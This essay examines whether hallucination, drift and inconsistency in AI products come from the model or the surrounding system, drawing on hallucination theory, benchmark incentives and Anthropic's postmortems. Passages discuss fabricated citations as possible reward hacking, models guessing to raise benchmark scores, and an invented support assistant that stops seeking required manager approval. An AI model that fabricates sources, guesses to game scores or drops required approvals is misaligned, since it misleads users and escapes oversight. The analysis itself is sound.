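# Hallucination, drift and inconsistency in language models: model error or system design?

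## The language model, the system around it, and three names for failure

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text so that it can continue any text it receives. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and coding agents are products built around such models. When one of these products goes wrong, people usually call the failure a hallucination if it stated something false, drift if its behaviour changed over time, or an inconsistency if its answers conflict. Engineers and researchers disagree about where the defect behind such a failure lies. Some place it in the network, some place it in the software around the network, and others think the name of the failure is not enough to tell.

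### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Separate software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit.

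Suppose the text so far is "Refunds usually take", and the model gives "five" a probability of 50%, "three" 30%, "ten" 15%, "two" 3% and "seven" 2%. The software draws at random in these proportions, so about one run in two continues with "five" and one in fifty with "seven". Developers can narrow the draw with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a threshold p. At p = 0.9 the software would keep "five", "three" and "ten" and discard the other two. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical thresholds for its Claude models. Another setting, the temperature T, replaces each probability pᵢ by pᵢ^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the chance of "five" rises from 50% to about 69%, and at T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, commercial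 services can return different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, sets out to explain why.

The 50% describes how texts like this one continue, and no step in this procedure looks up how long refunds take. The figure depends on the training and on the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. If the context also contains a page from the shop stating that refunds take three days, the probability of "three" will normally go up, even though the network is the same.

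Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns text into probabilities, and ordinary use does not change them. A model therefore keeps nothing between calls. Claude's programming interface is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to resend the earlier turns with each new question. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise describes each request as independent and stateless in its developer documentation. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. The developer then doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still has to go back into the context, and OpenAI still bills for all of it at every turn. If a product greets a customer by name a week later, it is because a program saved the name and put it back into the context. If the program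 leaves out a line of the conversation, that line has no effect on the next call.

### What a deployed system adds

A customer deals with a system, and the model is one component of it. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The usual additions are listed below.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Serving software | Runs the model on the provider's machines and draws each token |
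| Sampling settings | Control the draw, for example through top-p and temperature |
| System prompt | Gives the developer's standing instructions, which go into the context of every call |
| Harness | Builds the context for each call, runs the tools and keeps the records |
| Retrieval | Searches a collection of documents and copies passages into the context |
| Memory store | Keeps records outside the model and supplies them to later contexts |
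| Tools | Programs that the model's output can call on, such as one that pays out a refund |

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for doubtful cases: a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, together with the architecture needed to use them. The weights therefore count, and so do the small add-on sets of weights that some developers train to adapt a model to their purpose, but the system prompt, the retrieval database and the temperature do not. Safety filters are harder to classify because some follow hand-written rules and others contain trained networks of their own. Companies add to the confusion when they sell a model with its filters and system prompt and call the whole package a "model". A complaint that "the model got worse" may then be about the filters or the system prompt.

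In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai also had to distinguish a language model from the system around it, when it convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held the developers responsible rather than the underlying model because it found that components the developers had added had elicited the output.

The harness influences what the model receives more than any other added part. Definitions of it vary in breadth. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent products, most of them for coding, counts everything except the model as harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) requires a loop that alternates between the model's output and actions, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control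 that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. It treats memory that lasts from one session to the next as optional. A narrower definition than either is more useful for tracing failures. Under this definition, the harness is the program that builds the model's input, runs its tools and keeps its records, while the document collection, the memory store and the tools are separate parts that can fail separately.

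*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the aim of a harness as supplying "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at every step.

That is a demanding standard, and products differ widely in how much they do to meet it. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, just appends each step to its history, whereas OpenAI's Codex maintains a memory from one session to the next. Even if both used the same model, it would receive different text on Thursday about Monday's work. The context window also sets a hard limit on how many tokens one request can hold, including output. When a history outgrows the window, the harness has to drop something or replace the history with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction.

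### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, which studies how far people can justifiably trust computing systems, had terms for breakdowns long before language models existed. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying a fault is therefore a matter of judgement, and two competent people may disagree about what caused the same error.

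Suppose a shop changes its opening hours but leaves the old page in the collection its assistant searches. The old page is a fault, which stays dormant until a customer asks about opening hours. Retrieval then copies the page into the context, and the system is in error. If the reply gives the old hours, the system has failed. An error does not always lead to a failure. If the new page is also in the context, the model may still give the correct hours.

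Suppose that both pages were in the context and the reply still gave the old hours. The leftover page is one fault, and the lack of a rule to prefer the newer page is another. The model's failure to use the dates printed on the pages is arguably a third. Repairing any one of these might have prevented the wrong answer, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures are often later found to have several coexisting faults behind them. Their scheme also applies at every level, so a false sentence is a failure of the model but a fault in the system that contains it, where a later check may still catch it. A system can also meet its specification and still fail if the specification was inadequate. For example, an assistant can follow all its instructions and still send a customer to a closed shop because the instructions never mention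 public holidays.

A well-documented case comes from Anthropic. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse, and the company's engineers eventually found three separate bugs in the serving software:

- A routing mistake sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to the way the company spread its traffic.
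- A wrong configuration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the text, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English questions.
- A rewrite of the code that selects tokens exposed a defect in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. As a result, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the draw.

Most of the bad answers probably each came from just one of these bugs, but from outside, the combined effect looked like what Anthropic describes as "random, inconsistent degradation". A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler defect until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. None of the three bugs changed the trained weights.

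### Hallucination, drift and inconsistency

A hallucination is a claim in the output that is false according to the source treated as authoritative, though which source that should be is a separate question. Drift is a change in behaviour over time, whether between product releases, during deployment or within a single conversation. Inconsistency means that outputs differ or conflict where they should agree.

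These labels overlap. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) presents a taxonomy of fifteen kinds of failure but no experiments of its own. Its definition of drift includes cases where the same prompt yields different outputs over time because of random sampling, which many people would call inconsistency. Vinay also classes hallucination and self-contradiction as errors internal to the model, yet concludes that the breakdowns in the taxonomy are system failures, not model failures. Both can be true if a system should catch its model's errors, but then an engineer cannot tell from the label "system failure" where the fault began.

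Three more terms help with that. Memory is information from earlier calls that the system supplies again later, usually from a memory store. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and who said it. This record can be easy to lose. For example, Anthropic lets developers write the earlier messages marked as the assistant's in a request to Claude, so the mark doesn't prove that Claude wrote them. A commitment is an accepted constraint, decision or promise that later outputs should respect until someone with the authority to change it does so.

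### A support assistant with three problems

In this invented example, a shop runs a support assistant built on a model rented from a provider. The system prompt requires the assistant to get a manager's approval before promising any refund. Retrieval searches the shop's policy pages, a memory store holds notes on each customer, and a tool pays out refunds. A customer receives an order of kitchen appliances, several of them damaged, and writes back and forth with the assistant for most of a week.

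Early on, the assistant cites a 90-day "no questions asked" refund policy. The shop has no such policy, and most people would call this a hallucination. The assistant asks the manager to approve the first few refunds, then only some, and by the end of the week none. People would call that drift. On Monday it offers 80 euros for a dented coffee machine, and on Thursday it offers 60 euros for the same machine with the same dent. People would call that inconsistency. The chat transcript contains what the assistant wrote but not the context behind each reply, so the causes are still unknown.

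There are three views of what such labels show. The first is that the fault lies in the model, whose training has left it with false associations or made it unreliable at following instructions. The second is that the fault lies in the system around the model. Pandruju (2026), a cloud architect at Amazon Web Services, writes in *AI Doesn’t Break Where You Think* that "in most cases, the model is not the problem". The third is that hallucination, drift and inconsistency name symptoms, and a fault in either place can cause any of them, so the shop cannot tell from the name alone what to repair.

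## The view that the fault lies in the model

On this view, the support assistant cited a 90-day refund policy because the network gave a high probability to a false sentence, and the software around it only passed that sentence on. The shop can rewrite its system prompt or change its harness, but the weights stay the same, so the next product built on them will have the same tendency. The case is strongest if someone can show that ordinary training leads a model to make false statements in any product.

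In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to prove this. They treat the two main stages of training separately. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, put the result about the first stage bluntly in a talk with the same title, saying that pretraining "provably encourages hallucinations".

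### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Someone who writes only true statements about birthdays must, in some sense, be able to tell true ones from false ones. If nobody could learn to make that distinction from the available data, nobody could learn from it to write only true statements.

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by splitting a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E. They assume that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain many, so real models should have higher error rates than the theorem requires.

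Next comes a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any base model can do this task: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items this procedure gets wrong, then

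err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises in both of the ways the procedure can go wrong. It can accept an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E| for it to be accepted, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The procedure can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts have a total probability of 30% in the training distribution, which makes them 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also places 30% of its probability below the threshold. Little of this can be on valid texts, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must be on errors.

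The bound can be worked out for a person whose birthday is missing from the training data, when the only allowed replies are the 365 dates. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the false items correctly and all the valid ones incorrectly, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is slightly higher.

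Both correction terms matter. A true/false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its fit to the data, so training would be incomplete. But a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ. The theorem rules out a base model that fits its data well and never errs on facts it had no way to learn.

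### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the training data missed from the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. They use an old estimate by Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) calls this chance the missing mass. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

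The "about" hides some arithmetic. For N training examples, a share sr of facts seen once, and questions that each have at least m wrong answers, the theorem gives

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays m is 364. With a million examples and perfect calibration, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%, and with 100 million examples the guarantee rises to 18%. So the popular version holds for large collections. It also cannot get much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most slightly above sr.

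The theorem covers facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help with the next. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit this account less well, because they tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages and in other people's bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a poor model could be to blame here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns as largely corroborating the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

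Letter counting is another case where the error comes from a poor model, not from a relevant fact missing from the training data. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The network receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

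### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain. According to Kalai and colleagues, the way the field grades models discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

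OpenAI's own models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly but just 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a declined question scores zero, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56.

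They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. A grader picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it scores better by abstaining. The table shows the expected score at 60% confidence under other rules.

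| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The *Nature* version tests the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, a version of the method raised all four models' scores at every error penalty the researchers tried.

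Another result from the same experiment more strongly supports the view that the fault lies in the model. Without the precaution, and with penalties of 3 or 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little, so a clear instruction was not enough to undo the effects of training.

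Benchmarks influence training only indirectly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to a possibly more direct influence, the human raters whose preferences many developers use in post-training. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the model that learns to predict their ratings picks up the same preference.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of such incentives. Naboulsi argues that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some base models and others from later stages of post-training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models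 but not in the original base models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

The rise is what one would expect if post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that it would concentrate on the questions where fabrication is most tempting, and it did not. Models might also produce citations when asked, real or fabricated, simply because they have learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards cause the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication changes too.

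### Signals inside the network

The evidence so far comes from proofs and outputs, but if the fault lies in the model, there should also be evidence in the network itself. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers described features in Claude (patterns of internal activity with an identifiable role) that mark an entity as known and suppress a default refusal to answer. A mechanism like this could cause hallucination if a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

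A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the information needed for the right one. Simhi and colleagues distinguish these errors from those caused by missing information. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because supplying a document may provide missing information, but it is less clear why it should help a model that already had the information and didn't use it.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's judgement that it can answer a question relates to whether it can. They garbled the model's internal representation of a factual question's subject, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and checked which layers brought back the yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, these layers were about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work with the same technique, on other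 models, had located facts roughly a third of the way through. The judgement therefore seems to be a separate step that can go wrong by itself.

Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. The study measured this judgement as the probability that a question the model can answer receives a higher "yes" score than one it can't, so 0.5 is chance level. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while this measure fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Some models now declined questions they would have got right, and larger ones leaned towards answering questions they got wrong. Extra training on the judgement itself restored it and kept nearly all of the new knowledge.

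This is about as direct as evidence for a model fault gets, since the researchers changed only the weights. However, they tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may not fail in the same proportions. The result also means that a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may teach it their contents but make it worse at recognizing which questions it can answer.

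### Errors with everything in the context

Missing facts explain why a model invents a policy or a birthday, but not why it answers wrongly when the context contains everything it needs. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested for this second kind of error with simple arithmetic. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, Carol gives him 2, and he then loses 2 and another 3. The model has to give Leo's final total, which is 12.

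They gave such items to 18 models, with the starting values and all the updates in a single prompt. The test used no memory store or retrieval, and no harness shortened the history. The models were right 84.9% of the time on single-step arithmetic, but only 31.7% of the time after three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than a tenth of the items right. Some errors did not look like slips in addition. In a control test, none of the updates affected the person in the question, so the answer was the starting value. On the simplest version of this test, nine of the models gave a total of 95 answers in the required format, and 86 were wrong.

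The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, because they were told to give a single number and the software limited them to 16 tokens. When Hou and colleagues told the same models to think step by step and gave them 512 tokens, accuracy on the same items rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. The 16-token limit had cut off 217 of the 1,080 original answers, so some of the original failures were not arithmetic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 under the short limit, with every answer cut off, and 60 out of 60 under the longer one.

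The drop from 84.9% to 31.7% is therefore weak evidence that models cannot keep track of changes, and better evidence that many of them cannot do so reliably in one go. GPT-5.2 was an exception, getting 56 of the 60 items right under the strict rules with its reasoning mode off. A product that accepts only a bare number or a short entry in a form field may impose much the same conditions, even if nobody intended it to.

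Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey a much wider range of breakdowns and conclude that some are "intrinsic to LLM architectures". They include in this group limits on holding and updating information, as when an earlier value in the context interferes with a newer one, and a tendency to stick to a learned pattern after the situation has changed. The studies they draw on trace such failures to two sources. Attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of its context against each other, can spread too thinly on complex tasks, and next-token training favours the statistically likely continuation over a reasoned one.

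Someone who holds this view can also blame the model for what happened in the shop. The requirement to get a manager's approval was in the system prompt, and so in the context of every call all week. If the assistant still stopped asking, the model failed to use information it had, much as models sometimes restate a rule correctly and then break it. This inference assumes that the harness sent the full system prompt with every call, which the transcript is not enough to confirm.

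A limitation can also be "intrinsic" to a model's architecture without causing failures in a product designed around it. The remedies that Song and colleagues list include better training and new architectures, but also step-by-step prompting and retrieval, which leave the model's weights unchanged.

### How far the case reaches

The theorem about base models has the same gap. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

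*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the account above beside a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a function that gives the true answer. If declining to answer counts as a mismatch, the two results are compatible, and the proof matters little to a shop that would accept "I'll ask a colleague" as a response.

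Adding a search tool also does not establish that system design is to blame, because a model that training has pushed towards guessing may still guess when a search finds nothing useful. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, all of which search a database of cases before they answer. Those figures do not show whether the search missed the right case or the model failed to use it.

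The experiments do not cleanly separate model error from system design. The precaution that cut errors in four leading models consisted of two extra calls and a comparison, which a harness can do without changing the weights. A sentence in the prompt can raise errors by as much as the precaution lowered them. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% of the SimpleQA questions with no mention of scoring in the prompt, and to 76.7% with an instruction that abstaining would earn nothing. The weights were the same in both runs, but someone who saw only the second set of answers might well have called it a bad model.

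The argument about grading again shifts part of the blame, this time to people. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This explains why models guess, and it is compatible with the view that the fault lies in the model. Even if benchmark designers are responsible for the tendency to guess, it is still in the weights when the shop rents the model. The shop can't rewrite the benchmarks, but it can choose a model that abstains more readily, or add a check.

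The definition of truth used in the proofs also matters. *Innovation* (2026) builds on a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, and notes that in the earlier paper's framework a fact is whatever the distribution of training documents contains. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 proof is more general, but it still evaluates a reply using only the prompt and the response, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors depend on context the model never received.

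The 90-day refund policy may be an error of this sort. The shop's real policy was probably never in the training data, so the model could only have got it from the context. If retrieval supplied the right page and the assistant still cited 90 days, the model was probably at fault. If retrieval returned nothing, the model should still have abstained, but the shop had also not given it the policy.

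## The view that the fault lies in the system around the model

Software outside the model decides what goes into its context, so many engineers look for the fault there first. They may find a search that returned nothing, a summary that left out a line, or a saved note with no record of who wrote it. On this view, even an excellent model will fail if the system around it has no lasting memory and keeps no record of commitments or of where information came from.

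### Memory, provenance and commitments

Mishra (2026), in *Commitment-Carrying Agent State*, argues that AI agents are brittle over long tasks chiefly because they lack "a stable decision state". More memory would not be enough, since existing systems already replay transcripts, retrieve old notes and write summaries. But they reduce observations, assumptions, promises and plans to the same undifferentiated text. Mishra calls this semantic state collapse and traces four kinds of failure to it:

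- A dormant constraint drops out of sight until the moment it applies.
- An agent's own guess comes back later as evidence.
- A subtask loses the goal it was supposed to serve.
- A plan survives after the circumstances have changed.

"A transcript is a log, not a control state," Mishra writes.

The shop's problems fit this account. The assistant may have invented the 90-day policy only once, and the harness may then have saved it to the memory store as a fact about the shop. Every later reply that cited the policy would then have been faithful to its context. Monday's offer of 80 euros was a promise, but it is one sentence among hundreds in the transcript, and a summary could easily leave it out.

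Mishra would have agents act on a list of typed commitments instead. For the coffee machine, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Refund 80 euros for the dented coffee machine |
| Provenance | The assistant offered it on Monday, and the manager approved it |
| Valid while | The order number and the photos match |
| Discharged when | The refund tool has paid |
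| Owner | The shop |
| Priority | Overrides any later estimate by the assistant |

A program could then block an offer of 60 euros on Thursday, no matter how high a probability the model gave it. The design also includes an "epistemic firewall", which stops the agent's own text from silently becoming evidence.

Mishra proves that compressing the history does not change what the agent does, as long as the compression keeps the commitments that matter. But Mishra ran no experiments, and the proof is about an agent that acts on its record, whereas a language model can ignore a record in its context.

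Pandruju, the cloud architect quoted earlier, makes a similar argument from experience. A company's assistant looks up past interactions, fetches data from internal services and passes all of it to the model. If the search returns an outdated page or a service fails without reporting an error, the model will reply anyway. Adding more context can make things worse, because irrelevant and conflicting passages accumulate. Pandruju concludes that an apparent hallucination is "often a system failure", but gives no counts, so "often" is a practitioner's impression.

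One can also accept that models have a weakness and still look to the system for the remedy. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a model's weights are an unreliable record of where a fact came from, and that the system should therefore enforce traceability to sources as a fixed rule.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented example is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit files and run programs. Users had complained for weeks that it had become worse. Engineers traced the complaints to three changes in the product. These changes also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic found that the API, which developers use to call the models directly, was unaffected.

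On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from "high" to "medium". It did so because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change on 7 April. It published no figure for the loss in quality. The software had worked as intended throughout, and the fault was the decision to lower the default, which Anthropic calls "the wrong tradeoff".

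**Deleted reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can later refer to the reasons for its earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next call cheaper. After a long break the text is no longer cached, so resuming the session is slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore decided to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

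A bug repeated the clearing on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

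The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the bug reduced quality. Of the three changes, this one fits Mishra's thesis best, because the history still showed what Claude had done but no longer showed why.

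Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The 3% figure is the only numerical estimate of lost quality that Anthropic published for the three changes.

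### Why users blamed the model

Claude Code users see the name of a model and the work it produces. They could not see the deleted reasoning or the new line in the system prompt, and people naturally apply the words "forgetful" and "less intelligent" to a model.

The timing made the pattern harder to recognize. A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Someone who kept the default settings and left sessions idle for long periods had two problems at once in early April. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes affected anyone with an up-to-date version. The combined result looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

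Many users lost patience in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions. It also quoted a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

Some of the complaints were based on careful measurement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her results match the symptoms Anthropic later explained, but she could not tell from session files alone whether the weights, the effort setting or the missing history was responsible.

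InfoQ also reports a complaint from Reddit users, which the postmortem does not address. They say that Claude Code passes subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. If so, a user who says "the model got worse" may be right about a particular subtask because the harness sent it to a different model, even though neither model's weights have changed.

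The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had a real basis and that "the models themselves were not to blame". His blog post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, takes its title from Anthropic's post on the complaints. His conclusion about the models depends largely on Anthropic's account, because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights.

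### When the serving software is at fault

The three serving bugs of August and September 2025 were in a different part of the system, the software that ran the model. They could put a Thai word in an English answer even when the context was perfectly assembled. Calling the same model from another harness would not have helped, whereas in April 2026 a developer could have avoided the trouble that way.

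Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that complaints about the models' decline were justified this time, although such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's first notice described a problem with Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours, but the full investigation found that misrouting had begun on 5 August and that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so a follow-up question was likely to reach the same wrong server, and one user could have repeated problems while another user of the same product noticed nothing.

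Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The compiler bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

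Both cases come from Anthropic, which has many engineers and millions of users. Proponents of the system view also need evidence from other products to show that such faults are common.

Vinay sorts fifteen failure modes into three groups of five, according to where they arise. Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Input and context failures arise before the model writes anything, for instance when the system cuts off an early part of the conversation or supplies conflicting instructions. System and operational failures come afterwards, when a tool breaks, an answer violates a business rule or a company saves money at the expense of accuracy. The boundaries are loose, since a call to a nonexistent tool counts as a system failure even though the model made up the tool's name. Still, in describing cost-cutting in 2025, Vinay anticipated part of the Claude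 Code case by writing that users would notice the decline long before monitoring detected it.

Vinay compiled the taxonomy from published research. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) draws on incidents in a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant handles about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps a collection of notes and sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong but every automated indicator still showed normal operation.

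Wu sorted the failures into five classes by mechanism. Eight involved an operational step that nobody had performed or a diagnostic tool that was blocked. In five, a layer of software suppressed an error or removed information about its cause. Four came from code that made a false assumption about its surroundings, and one came from a quirk of the operating system. Wu calls the remaining four chained hallucination and fabrication, in which an earlier fault leads to a confident but false message to the user.

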